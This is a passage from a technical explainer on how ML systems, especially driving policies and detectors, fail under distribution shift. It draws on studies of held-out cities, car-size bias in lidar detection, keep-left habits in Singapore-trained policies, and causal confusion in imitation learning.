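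Neither method isolates a proxy, because a proxy can show up in either term. If a classifier relies on grass to recognise cows, its error will rise when more of the cows are on sand, but the picture still determines the right answer, so the methods attribute the rise to a change of inputs. In Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the same red digit is likely to have one label in training and the other in the test, so the methods attribute the failure to a changed relation between image and label.

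### Three reference scores

To say that a score has dropped, one needs something to compare it with. Koh and colleagues discuss three main comparisons.

| Reference score | Training data | Test data | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | Old environments | Unused examples from the old environments | The new environments may just be harder |
| Test-to-test | New environments | Unused examples from the new environments | It needs about as much labelled data from the new environments as from the old |
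| Mixed-to-test | Old environments plus some data from the new ones | Unused examples from the new environments | One model has to fit both, so the reference score may be too low |

Train-to-train is the usual choice because it requires no extra training and no labelled training data from the new place. But it changes the test data as well as the training data, so it can't show whether the model has learned a proxy or the new city is simply harder. The other two keep the test data fixed and change only the training data.

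Two of these reference scores are available for MAX in liver cells. The model scored 68.3 on its own cell types, and a model trained on liver scored 57.6 on liver. The first model scored 45.0 on liver, which was held out of its training. About 11 points of the 23-point drop reflect the difficulty of the liver data, which are noisier, and about 13 reflect the move to a new environment. The 13-point figure could be too low, because the liver model was trained on only one type of cell.

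Sometimes a model does worse in one environment entirely because prediction is harder there. Koh and colleagues trained a model to predict whether pedestrians stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. At a threshold that found 60% of the weapons, 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged were carrying a weapon, compared with 36.2% of the white pedestrians. When they trained on the same number of stops, all of Black pedestrians, the figure for Black pedestrians was 13.1%. The researchers conclude that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. A method for removing spurious features would be unlikely to help.

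Training on both environments together also tests whether a single model can handle both. For another protein, JUND, models trained separately on each cell type averaged 62.4, while models trained on several types together averaged 54.1 on the same types. Either the network was too limited or its inputs lacked something that differs between cells. Developers who see this pattern need a better model or more informative inputs before they look for a proxy.

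### Wheat fields on five continents

The wheat dataset in WILDS shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The task is to draw a box around every wheat head, the grain-bearing spike, in photographs taken from above. Koh and colleagues trained a detector on images from 18 photography sessions in Europe, chose its settings using sessions in Asia and Africa, and tested it on 21 sessions in Australia and North America. Accuracy is the number of correct boxes divided by the total of correct boxes, false boxes and missed heads, averaged so that every session counts equally.

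The detector scored 77.1% on new images from the European sessions, 68.6% on the Asian and African sessions, and 51.2% on the Australian and North American sessions. A developer who had held out only the Asian and African sessions would have expected a drop of about 9 points instead of 26.

But wheat grows more densely in some regions, and tightly packed heads are harder to tell apart. To control for this, the researchers randomly divided each test session in half. They put one half into the training set in place of existing images, keeping its size the same, and tested on the other half. The detector trained on this mixed set scored 63.3%, and the European detector scored 49.6% on the same test images. About half of the apparent drop remained after they controlled for difficulty.

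The gap varied widely by site.

| Session | Mixed training | Europe only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 78.3% | 77.1% | 1.2 |
| Ciudad Obregon, Mexico (third session) | 65.6% | 63.3% | 2.3 |
| Manhattan, Kansas (third session) | 73.3% | 48.9% | 24.4 |
| Maricopa, Arizona (first session) | 48.9% | 17.9% | 31.0 |
| Maricopa, Arizona (second session) | 34.7% | 16.0% | 18.7 |

Kansas is a clearer case of failure to generalise than Arizona, because the mixed detector did well there and the European one didn't. Arizona would be the first place to investigate based on the European detector's scores alone, but part of the trouble there is that the photographs have strong contrast and leaves cover some of the heads, which lowered the mixed detector's scores too. Some small Australian sessions provide little evidence either way. In one, 88% of the images contained no wheat heads, and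 an empty image scores either 0 or 100%.

The 13.7-point average gap does not measure how much the detector relied on spurious features, because local images could help by teaching it to recognise unfamiliar varieties of wheat as well as by correcting a proxy. The mixed detector also trained on images from the same fields, days and cameras as the test images, so it might have learned shortcuts that work only in those sessions, as Zech and colleagues' network learned to recognise hospitals. Such shortcuts would make the gap too large, while having to fit all the sites with one model would make it too small. Data augmentation, which Koh and colleagues did not use, might also have narrowed the gap.

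### Changing one factor at a time

Location made a large difference in the wheat data, but the variety of wheat, the camera and much else also changed with location. The four Kansas sessions differed mainly in the wheat's stage of growth, and their gaps were similar, at 20 to 24 points. Growth stage therefore probably wasn't the main cause, but the researchers couldn't determine what was.

Mallak and Maalouf (2026) plan such comparisons in advance in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*. They describe each driving environment by five factors: rural or urban scene, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. They train a driving policy in one environment and test it in environments that differ from it in exactly one, two or three factors. The tests run in VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into scenes that respond to the policy's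 steering. Each setting has 100 episodes, with the same routes and random seeds for every policy compared. An episode succeeds if the policy drives for 200 simulator steps (just under seven seconds) without an event that ends it early.

| Change from the training environment | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.15% |
| Day to night | 31.00% |
| Cars to animals | 10.27% |
| Dry to rain | 6.86% |
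| Rural to urban and day to night | 28.63% |
| Spring to summer and day to night | 81.02% |

The effects of individual changes can't simply be added together. Combining a move to a city with nightfall did slightly less harm than either change alone, while combining a change of season with nightfall did severe harm. The direction of a change also matters, since going from night to day caused a drop of 67.4%. Developers therefore can't assume that testing each factor separately will show them how combinations turn out.

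The number of changes does not measure difficulty either. One policy without pretrained image features succeeded in 100% of episodes in its training environment, and in 63%, 56% and 49% after one, two and three changes. A policy that used features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained vision-language model, averaged 89%, 88% and 90% after one, two and three changes. Its average was higher after three changes than after two because some combinations of changes are easier than others.

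A weakness of this design is that changing one factor label may change more than one thing in the scene. VISTA builds its scenes from recordings, so an urban scene shows a different road from a rural one, and a night scene presumably comes from a different drive than a day scene. The BLIP-2 policy trained on rural roads on dry summer days succeeded in 60.6% of urban episodes in the same conditions, but in 80.7% in rain and 84.8% at night. Rain and darkness would hardly help if city streets themselves were the problem, so something about those particular daytime drives may have caused the failures.

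Mallak and Maalouf then added rural night driving to the training data, and success in the daytime urban test rose from 60.6% to 70.1%, although the policy still hadn't trained on any urban roads. Some of that gain could be chance, since each setting had 100 episodes, but it is still a reason not to assume that a factor with a large drop is the one missing from the training data.

### From a drop to a named proxy

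A factor that lowers the score isn't necessarily a proxy. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) makes much the same distinction as that between correlation shift and diversity shift, but also separates values that were rare in training from values that never occurred there. A policy trained by day and tested at night faces lighting that never occurred in training. If it fails, it can't cope with darkness, but it wasn't necessarily using daylight to decide what to do.

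To expose a proxy, the test should use values familiar from training but break the link between them. The car's test needs four types of scene, made from pedestrians and stripes that look much like those in training. The table gives the behaviour expected under each of three explanations for a drop in performance.

| Scene | Car gives way to pedestrians | Car slows for stripes | Car can't detect pedestrians here |
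|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on stripes | Slows | Slows | Drives on |
| Pedestrian, no stripes | Slows | Drives on | Drives on |
| Stripes, no pedestrian | Drives on | Slows | Drives on |
| Neither | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |

A test with only the second type of scene would reveal a dangerous car but couldn't distinguish the proxy from the missing skill. Empty crossings can, because a car that brakes smoothly at one and holds its lane is competently doing the wrong thing, which is characteristic of goal misgeneralization. The view must be clear in these scenes, since a careful driver also slows at an empty crossing when a van could be hiding someone.

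Developers can look for such scenes in recordings from the held-out city, matching them by road width, traffic, lighting and the car's speed. The scenes in a matched pair will still differ in unrecorded ways, so a conclusion needs many pairs. The best natural pairs come from a single place that changes. If a city removes the markings from a crossing, for example, footage from before and after shows the same street and mostly the same people. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for such natural interventions when designing tests, and give a pandemic as an example. Developers can also erase the stripes from an image, but they should make an equally large edit to an irrelevant part of the image to check whether the system is reacting to traces of the editing.

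The same layout works for classifiers. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. The informative X-rays show either a collapsed lung with no tube yet or a recovered lung with the tube still in place.

### What a pass shows

A model may keep its score in a new environment because the proxy still works there. The chest-tube model would score well at a second hospital that also X-rays most patients after treatment. Suomela and colleagues' route-repeating robot policies passed in Kisumu for the same reason.

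A task can also be too easy to reveal a difference between environments. Koh and colleagues found that performance barely dropped between New York and California when a model only had to identify which types of object appeared in a driving image. They suspect it would drop more on harder tasks, such as marking exactly where each object is.

If the held-out environment is easier than the training ones, a model can generalize poorly to it without its accuracy dropping. Koh and colleagues trained a model to predict star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews in four product categories. It was 75.4% accurate in those categories and 75.2% accurate on clothing reviews, which it hadn't trained on. But a model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on them, so the first model was nearly 8 points short of what was possible. The reference scores are therefore worth computing even when nothing seems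 to have gone wrong.

One way to check whether a test could have exposed a proxy is to run the test on a system known to rely on that proxy. For the car, that could be a simple controller that receives only the position of the nearest stripes. If this controller also does well in the held-out city, the test can't show whether the real system has learned the same rule. If the controller fails badly and the real system passes, that is good evidence that the real system doesn't rely on this proxy, though it may still rely on another.

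The strength of that evidence depends on the number of distinguishing situations, which can be small even in a large test. Suppose the test contains 10,000 scenes, but someone crosses away from the stripes in only 20 of them. If the car gives way in all 20, its true failure rate in such scenes could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such scenes without a failure. This assumes that the scenes are independent, and 300 recordings of people crossing the same street outside the same school would be much weaker evidence.

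## What changes of city and country reveal in driving data

Public driving datasets usually record the city where each scene took place, so researchers can hold out a whole city and see what fails there. Many of these tests are *zero-shot transfers*, in which the system runs in the new city without further training on data from it. The drops in performance range from one percentage point to more than seventy, and they depend at least as much on the task and the system as on how far apart the cities are.

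### Recognising objects in New York and California

The smallest drop in accuracy comes from BDD100K, a large collection of driving footage from the United States. Koh and colleagues used its New York images to train the model that only had to identify which types of object appear in an image. The model was 87.9% accurate in New York and 86.9% accurate in California.

The right answer doesn't depend on the state, since what counts as a bus is the same on both coasts. But the model could still be using shortcuts that work in both places, such as inferring that there is a traffic light from the look of a junction.

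### German car sizes on American roads

Locating cars in three dimensions is harder, and a change of country reduced accuracy far more. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied detectors that use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams and returns a cloud of points. The detector has to draw a box around each car with the right position, direction and size. They trained a detector on each of five datasets and tested each detector on all five: KITTI, from in and around Karlsruhe, Germany; Waymo, Lyft and Argoverse, from American cities; and nuScenes, from Boston and Singapore.

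On clearly visible cars within 30 m in Waymo's American scenes, a detector trained on Waymo's data had an average precision of 85.3 out of 100, while one trained on KITTI had 11.9. A predicted box counted as correct if the volume it shared with the true box was more than 70% of the total volume the two covered. Both detectors were tested on the same scenes, so the difference can't come from American scenes being harder.

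To find the cause, the researchers first lowered the overlap required between predicted and true boxes. On the German scenes, once the threshold fell below about 40%, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the German one, so they had found the cars but drawn the boxes badly. The researchers then set the box around each detected car to the car's true size, without changing its position or direction. The German detector's score on Waymo's scenes rose from 11.9 to 77.1, and the Waymo detector's score on German scenes rose from 13.1 to 78.2.

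Differences in car size cause errors because lidar hits only the sides of a car that face the sensor, so the detector has to estimate where the car ends from the cars in its training data. The best-selling vehicle was a compact about 4 m long in Germany and a pickup about 5 m long in the United States. Suppose a detector places a box of 4.0 × 1.8 × 1.5 m squarely inside a vehicle of 5.0 × 2.0 × 1.8 m. The box fills only 60% of the vehicle's volume, so it counts as a miss. Seen from above, it covers 72% of the area and counts as a hit. The German detector's actual score on Waymo's scenes likewise rose from 11.9 to 45.2 when boxes were compared from above, ignoring height.

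Their correction, *statistical normalisation*, needs only the average length, width and height of cars in the new place, not labelled scenes from it. They subtract the German averages from the American ones and add the difference to every labelled box in the German training scenes. They stretch the lidar points inside each box to match, then train the detector a little longer on the altered scenes. The researchers took the averages from the target datasets but suggest that vehicle registries or sales figures could supply them.

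| Training data → test data | No correction | Size correction | Tuning on ten labelled local scenes | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → Waymo | 11.9 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |
| KITTI → Argoverse | 27.7 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| KITTI → nuScenes | 13.3 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| Waymo → KITTI | 13.1 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 82.5 |

The correction closed between 43% and 68% of the gap to a locally trained detector. A cruder version, which adds the average difference to the detector's finished boxes, often made the results worse. On Argoverse it lowered the German detector's score from 27.7 to 9.0. The detector had based its boxes partly on the lidar data and partly on what it had learned in Germany, so they were already partly adjusted to the local cars, and adding the full difference overcorrected them.

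The comparison doesn't isolate the country, because the sensors differ too. KITTI used one 64-beam lidar, nuScenes one 32-beam lidar, and Waymo five lidars. A car in Waymo's data has about ten times as many points as one in nuScenes. Replacing the box sizes with the true ones is good evidence that size matters, because it changes nothing else. But true sizes would also help a locally trained detector, so the remaining gap isn't necessarily due to the sensors.

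Transfers between the American datasets give a better idea of how much the change of country contributed. A detector trained on Argoverse, which was collected in Miami and Pittsburgh, scored 40.2 on Waymo's scenes from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco, 45 points below the detector trained on Waymo. Some of the 73-point deficit of the detector trained on German data would therefore probably have appeared without a change of country.

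### Planning a path in Boston and Singapore

A planner computes where the car should go over the next few seconds. Most tests on nuScenes are *open-loop*, meaning that the car never acts on the plan. Researchers measure the distance between the planned positions and the human driver's actual positions. A small mistake therefore can't put the car in a worse position later, and a safe path counts as an error if it differs from the human's.

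In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of two camera-based planners, SparseDrive and VAD, in one city and tested them in the other. They then tuned each planner on recordings from the new city. The table gives the average error over three seconds.

| Planner | Transfer | No local training | After ordinary local tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | Boston → Singapore | 0.904 m | 0.544 m |
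| SparseDrive | Singapore → Boston | 1.014 m | 0.671 m |
| VAD | Boston → Singapore | 1.245 m | 1.193 m |
| VAD | Singapore → Boston | 1.157 m | 1.105 m |

Local recordings cut SparseDrive's error in Singapore by 40% but VAD's by only 4%. The streets and drivers were the same for both planners, so the gain from local data can't measure how different two cities are.

RoCA closed part of SparseDrive's gap without any local data. It keeps a library of human trajectories, each paired with a learned description of the scenes it suits. For a new scene, it predicts a trajectory from the most similar entries, and during training it pulls the planner towards that prediction. This reduced the Singapore error of a SparseDrive planner trained only in Boston from 0.904 m to 0.791 m, about a third of the improvement from ordinary local tuning. That part of the error came from fragile training rather than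 a lack of facts about Singapore.

RoCA also estimates how uncertain its predictions are, which can help developers choose local scenes for training. Ordinary tuning on 5% of Singapore's training data gave an error of 0.828 m when the scenes chosen were the most uncertain ones, and 0.891 m when they were chosen at random. Choosing scenes this way saves effort but may miss proxies, because a planner that has learned to keep right could be quite certain about a Singapore street that resembles one in Boston.

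#### How much is appearance?

Boston and Singapore differ in their buildings, vegetation and light as well as their roads. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) came close to varying appearance alone. Their benchmark, CityTransfer-Bench, uses nuScenes scenes from three areas of Singapore for training and scenes from Boston's Seaport for testing. They redrew Singapore scenes with an image generator, keeping the lanes and vehicles in place but taking the visual style from text descriptions of unlabelled images. They trained first on the redrawn scenes, then on the real Singapore ones.

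| Training data | Object detection (higher is better) | Mapping the scene from above (higher is better) | Planning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore only | 10.2 | 43.5 | 1.045 m |
| Plus scenes redrawn from Singapore descriptions | 11.2 | 46.1 | 1.169 m |
| Plus scenes redrawn from Boston descriptions | 13.1 | 50.8 | 0.984 m |
| Real scenes from both cities | 16.5 | 76.0 | 0.871 m |

The two middle rows differ only in which city's style the generator copied, and copying Boston's style gave better results on all three tasks, so appearance accounts for some of the gap. Most of the gap in mapping remained, which makes sense because the redrawn scenes still had Singapore's road layouts and traffic on the left. The last row exaggerates the benefit of local data because the model trained on both cities had 28,130 samples, while the Singapore model had only 12,435.

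Planning error can also rise without any change of city. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, added artificial disturbances to nuScenes images. Heavy random noise raised the UniAD planner's error from 0.94 m to 1.38 m, a larger change than local tuning made to SparseDrive. So an error of this size doesn't show whether a planner has the wrong goal or can't perceive the scene clearly. A planner can also become more dangerous while its average error barely changes. In simulated snow, the error of another planner, CoIRL-AD, rose only from 0.63 m to 0.64 m, while its collision rate rose from 0.18% to 0.53%.

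#### Two American cities can be as far apart

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, studied planners built on vision-language models, which take in images and text and write out a path. One planner, built on LFM2-VL, had an average error of 1.96 m in Boston and 4.51 m in Singapore. A version trained in Pittsburgh had an average error of 1.87 m there and 5.12 m in Miami. For two of the three models tested, the gap was larger between Pittsburgh and Miami than between Boston and Singapore, although traffic keeps right in both Pittsburgh and Miami.

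The Pittsburgh planner had 858 training samples and the Boston planner about 26,600, so their results don't show that Miami differs more from Pittsburgh than Singapore does from Boston. The main comparison also includes no planner trained in Singapore or Miami, so it can't rule out that those cities are simply harder. The exact figures are uncertain too, because the paper's introduction gives a quite different pair for Boston and Singapore, 0.15 m and 1.13 m.

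Their results show why the gap between cities is a poor target, since choosing the planner with the smallest gap can mean choosing the wrong one. One method trained the LFM2-VL planner only to make its internal features look alike in Boston and Singapore. The error in Singapore more than doubled, to 9.66 m, but the gap shrank from 2.55 m to 1.65 m because the planner had become very bad in Boston too. The paper's own method, MoLaRx, lowered the Singapore error to 4.25 m but widened the gap to 3.15 m, because Boston improved even more.

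To find where the change of city affects a model, Cui and colleagues matched each Singapore scene with a similar one from Boston. While the model processed the Singapore scene, they replaced some of its activations with those from the Boston scene and measured how far the planned path moved. Activations from the image had the largest effect in the earliest layers of all three models. In two of them, activations from the text, which includes the car's recent path, had a larger effect in later layers.

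This can guide repairs, but it can't identify a proxy. The researchers matched the scenes on only three numbers, so the pairs still differed in many ways besides the city. Also, a path that moves isn't necessarily better.

### The cars that kept left in Boston

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) avoids several of these problems. Its driving policies receive the positions of nearby vehicles, lanes and road edges instead of camera or lidar data, so differences between sensors matter much less. The tests are also *closed-loop*, meaning that a simulator carries out each action and the policy chooses its next action from the resulting situation.

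The researchers took 4,000 nine-second scenarios per city from nuPlan, using 3,200 for training and 800 for testing. They first trained a policy in each city to imitate the recorded human drivers. In the tests, copies of one policy controlled all the moving vehicles. An attempt succeeded if a vehicle came within 2 m of its goal before time ran out.

| Imitation policy | Success in Boston | Success in Singapore |
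|---|---|---|
| Trained in Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% |
| Trained in Singapore | 36.7% | 55.5% |

The two locally trained reference policies did equally well in their own cities, so the losses of 13 and 19 points can't come from one city being harder than the other.

Traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston, and one Boston scene shows that the Singapore policy had learned to keep left. The vehicles started in the correct lanes, but one drifted left into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. Of the four vehicles the policy controlled, three collided, two left the road, and none reached its goal. The Boston policy made the opposite mistake in Singapore, where two vehicles each drifted to their right and met head-on.

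#### How much the side of the road explains

The crash isn't typical of the Singapore policy's attempts in Boston, of which 11% failed with a collision, 27% failed after leaving the road (some did both), and 33% ran out of time.

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues mirrored the maps to test the effect of driving on the other side of the road. Traffic in the mirrored Boston keeps left, as it does in Singapore, but the Singapore policy's success rate in Boston rose only from 36.7% to 38.2%. The Boston policy's success rate in Singapore rose from 42.3% to 44.0% when that map was mirrored. These results suggest that the side of the road accounts for about a tenth of the drop in success rate between cities.

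That may be an underestimate. If a vehicle would have left the road at the next bend anyway, putting it on the correct side wouldn't make the attempt succeed. Mallak and Maalouf's tests had shown that the effects of separate changes don't simply add up. But other evidence also suggests that the side of the road isn't the main cause. In one Singapore scene with narrow lanes, two vehicles driven by the Boston policy drifted off the road within 2.4 seconds. This looks like a lack of skill on unfamiliar roads rather than a wrong goal.

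#### Retraining with a map and one reward

The researchers' remedy, called NOMAD, uses the new city's map but no recordings of how individual people drive there. It works as follows:

1. A program places vehicles on the lanes of the map, facing the direction of traffic, and sets each one a goal further along connected lanes. It draws their speeds and numbers from rough figures for the city. Eight scenes for each of 3,200 map segments give 25,600 scenes.
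2. Copies of the imitation policy from the old city drive all the moving vehicles. This is *self-play*, in which a policy learns by interacting with copies of itself.
3. Each vehicle receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road.
4. Training raises the reward but also applies a penalty if the policy stops considering actions that the imitation policy thought likely. This helps to keep the driving human-like.

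The reward does not specify a side of the road. Vehicles learn to keep right in Boston because, given their starting lanes, goals and oncoming traffic, doing so earns them more reward. Without properly placed starts and goals, they might have settled on either side, since keeping left is safe if everyone does it. The penalty in the last step pushes them towards the left, because the old policy favoured that side, so the reward has to outweigh the penalty.

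| Outcome | Singapore policy in Boston | After NOMAD | Boston policy in Singapore | After NOMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 18.8% | 1.3% | 33.3% | 0.6% |
| Collided | 3.1% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Did both | 8.1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Ran out of time | 33.3% | 9.7% | 20.5% | 6.5% |
| All failures | 63.3% | 13.6% | 57.7% | 7.7% |

In the Boston scene with the head-on crash, all four vehicles now kept right and reached their goals. The method also brought gains of similar size between Boston and Pittsburgh, two cities where traffic drives on the right.

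Only part of this improvement comes from adapting to the city. The imitation policies failed almost half the time even in their home city, so a billion steps of practice would probably have helped anywhere. The researchers checked this by running the same self-play on Boston scenarios and then testing the policy in Singapore. It did better than plain imitation but much worse than NOMAD, so practising on the local map matters. Adding 3,200 recordings of Singapore drivers to the local self-play improved results only modestly.

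The practice scenes didn't have to look much like real traffic. The typical distance between neighbouring vehicles was 124 m in the generated scenes and 27 m in the recorded ones, and a simple classifier separated the two almost perfectly. Along with the control experiment, this suggests that most of the effect came from the road layout.

Self-play might also teach habits that work only among copies of the same policy. To test for this, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues mixed policies from five separate training runs, and success hardly changed. They also had a self-play policy drive one vehicle among others that replayed recorded human paths. Its success rate was lower than in self-play but far above the imitation policy's.

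The success rates include attempts in which the vehicle hit something before reaching its goal. All the Singapore scenarios come from one district, so NOMAD practised on the same road network it was tested on. The researchers also estimated traffic density and speed limits from recordings of the target city, because their maps didn't include them. They argue that posted limits and traffic sensors could replace these estimates.

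### Is "keep left" a proxy or a local rule?

Whether "keep left" is a proxy depends on what the designers want. If they want a car that drives on whichever side local traffic uses, "keep left" is a proxy, because it matches that goal throughout Singapore but puts the car on the wrong side in Boston. If they only want a car for Singapore, "keep left" is a correct rule, and moving the car to Boston changes the task.

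It is more useful for a developer to ask whether the policy had enough information to do better. On an empty road without signs or markings, nobody could tell which side to use, and keeping left would be a reasonable guess for a driver from Singapore. The car detector also lacked information. It couldn't see the far side of an American pickup, so it estimated the size from its German training data, and the remedy was to supply average American car sizes.

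The Singapore policy had more information, including the positions of nearby lanes and vehicles, which usually show which side traffic uses. But training did not require it to use these cues, because keeping left had always worked. Similarly, the CoinRun agent did not need to learn to find the coin while the coin was always at the end of the level.

The case for goal misgeneralization is weaker here than in CoinRun, though, because goal misgeneralization requires the agent to remain competent. The CoinRun agent still dodged enemies skilfully, whereas the Singapore policy's vehicles also ran off the road, and many never arrived. The steady drift into the left lane looks like a wrong objective, but many of the other failures look like lost skill.

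NOMAD's success doesn't show what the corrected policy learned either. It may infer which side to drive on from the lanes, or it may have replaced "keep left" with "keep right". Running the Boston-adapted policy in Singapore again, without retraining, would help tell which. A better test would be to train a single policy on maps from both cities and try it in a third city where traffic drives on the left. The third city matters because a policy could learn to recognise Boston and Singapore and keep a separate habit for each. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues adapted a separate policy to each city and reported neither test.

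The reward function worked with the same three terms and weights in Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh. The researchers wrote it by hand instead of learning it from drivers, so it couldn't pick up one city's driving habits.

But this reward covers only part of good driving: it has no term for traffic signals, right of way or comfort. A policy trained from scratch in Singapore on the reward alone reached its goal about 99% of the time but drove less like a person than NOMAD did. It levelled off at 0.65–0.70 on a realism score that compares simulated with recorded driving, while NOMAD reached about 0.76. NOMAD's more human-like driving came from the recordings made in Boston. One reward can therefore serve several cities if the aim is to arrive without crashing or leaving the road, but these experiments don't show that one reward could capture considerate driving everywhere.

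### What Wayve and Waymo say about new cities

Companies that operate driving systems have also described how they enter new places, though their accounts are not controlled experiments. In 2025 Wayve, a British developer of driving software, published an account of taking its system to 500 cities. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues cite it as showing that a large model can drive without local training in cities similar enough to those in its training data, but still needs local recordings in cities with distinctly different traffic patterns.

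They cite Waymo, which runs robotaxis, as an example of gradual expansion from city to city. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Waymo would begin collecting data in Tokyo, with human drivers at the wheel. (Waymo also funds the lead author of the NOMAD paper.)

Both accounts fit the experiments, but neither the number of cities nor the decision to collect local data shows how much a system relies on a proxy. A system could drive in hundreds of cities and rarely encounter a situation that separates the proxy from the intended goal. Collecting data in Tokyo before driving there is sensible, but it doesn't reveal what the system would have got wrong without that data. An outsider would need failure rates from before and after local training, broken down by type of situation. "Close enough to the training data" also needs to be defined in advance, because otherwise any city where the system does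 well can count as close.

### The drops side by side

The measures in this table differ, so the sizes of the drops aren't comparable between rows. "At home" means in the training city, and "with local training" means the system was trained or tuned on data from the test location.

| Study and task | Shift | Drop | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, recognising objects | New York → California | 87.9% at home, 86.9% away | Little that matters for this task changes |
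| Wang, Chen and colleagues, locating cars in 3D | Germany → western US cities | 85.3 with local training, 11.9 without | Car sizes, together with different lidars |
| Yasarla and colleagues, planning with SparseDrive | Boston → Singapore | Error of 0.54 m with local tuning, 0.90 m without | Partly fragile training; the rest not isolated |
| Qian and colleagues, mapping the scene from above | Singapore → Boston | 76.0 with both cities, 43.5 with Singapore only | Appearance, road layout and less training data |
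| Cui and colleagues, planning with LFM2-VL | Boston → Singapore | Error of 1.96 m at home, 4.51 m away | Not isolated |
| Cui and colleagues, planning with LFM2-VL | Pittsburgh → Miami | Error of 1.87 m at home, 5.12 m away | Not isolated; very little training data |
| Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, reaching a goal in simulation | Singapore → Boston | 55.8% with local training, 36.7% without | Mostly unfamiliar roads; partly the habit of keeping left |

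## Proxies that hold in every environment available before deployment

Boston exposed the Singapore policy's habit of driving on the left, because traffic in Boston drives on the right. Some other proxies match the intended goal in every city, so comparing cities can't expose them. If a spurious feature predicts the correct answer equally well everywhere, a predictor that relies on it is invariant, has equal errors in all environments and scores just as well in any held-out city. IRM, REx and group DRO will all keep such a feature if it lowers the error.

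### A light that comes on when the driver brakes

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive by imitating recordings of a person driving. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

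A rough calculation shows why training would favour the light. Suppose the driver brakes for three seconds once a minute, the camera takes ten pictures a second, and the light in each picture reflects the driver's action one frame earlier. A policy that copies the light is wrong in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, or 2 frames out of 600. A policy that watches for pedestrians but starts and stops braking half a second later than the driver is wrong in 10 frames. But when the policy drives the car, the light can't come on until the car has started to brake, so a policy that copies the light never brakes.

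The recordings do contain frames that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, since the light is still off in the first frame of each stop. But the light works the same way everywhere, so footage from more cities contains these frames in roughly the same proportion. A test on recordings from an unseen city would miss the fault too. A test drive, even in the home city, would reveal it as soon as someone stepped into the road.

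De Haan and colleagues call this *causal misidentification*, or causal confusion. It arises easily in driving because a driver's last action affects both what the camera sees next and what the driver does next. To study it, they added the previous action to what the network could see in five simulated tasks. In three Atari games, for example, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. The resulting policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on new examples, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never performed well. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than policies without the number but scored lower.

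De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in which the same pattern appears. It compared two policies, only one of which saw the car's recent path, in a realistic driving simulator based on the video game GTA V.

| Policy | Prediction error on unused recordings (perplexity) | Distance (higher is better) | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
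| Doesn't see it | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy that predicted the recordings better needed about twice as many interventions. Suomela and colleagues' sidewalk robots had a similar problem when their networks took a sequence of recent images as input.

### Switching the light on by hand

The driver wouldn't brake if a passenger switched the brake light on by hand, and would still brake for a pedestrian if someone disconnected the light. Either intervention separates the two rules in any city. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can correctly predict the expert's response to such interventions only if it has identified the true causes of the expert's actions.

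Their method doesn't need anyone to guess which input is misleading. They train one network while repeatedly hiding random subsets of its inputs and indicating which ones it can see. The network then contains a policy for every possible subset. Two kinds of intervention can help find the right one:

- *Running the policies.* The researchers try out policies for different subsets and record the total reward of each run. A linear model estimates how much each input helps or hurts, so they don't have to try every subset.
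- *Asking the expert.* They collect situations by running the policies, pick those where the policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there.

Running the policies worked better. In two simple control tasks, it identified the correct causes after tens of runs. In the three Atari games, where each image was first compressed into 30 or 50 numbers, it improved performance in every game, and in two it matched a policy that had never seen the previous action. Asking the expert helped in the control tasks but not in the Atari games, probably because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect measure of playing well.

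The method also depends on having inputs that each describe one thing. When the researchers mixed the inputs of one control task, the score fell from −137 to −145 when the method used trial runs and from −140 to −165 when it used expert questions. They haven't tested the method on realistic driving. Some of the candidate policies would never brake, so a developer would have to run them in a simulator or on a closed track.

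### Predicting the path from the car's own speed

Developers could cover the brake light without losing anything useful. A car's own speed is harder to deal with, because a planner needs it to judge when to brake but can also use it as a shortcut. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examines this on nuScenes, the dataset behind most of the Boston and Singapore comparisons. It reports that planners could match the best existing results using only ego status (information about the car's own motion), with no input about the road.

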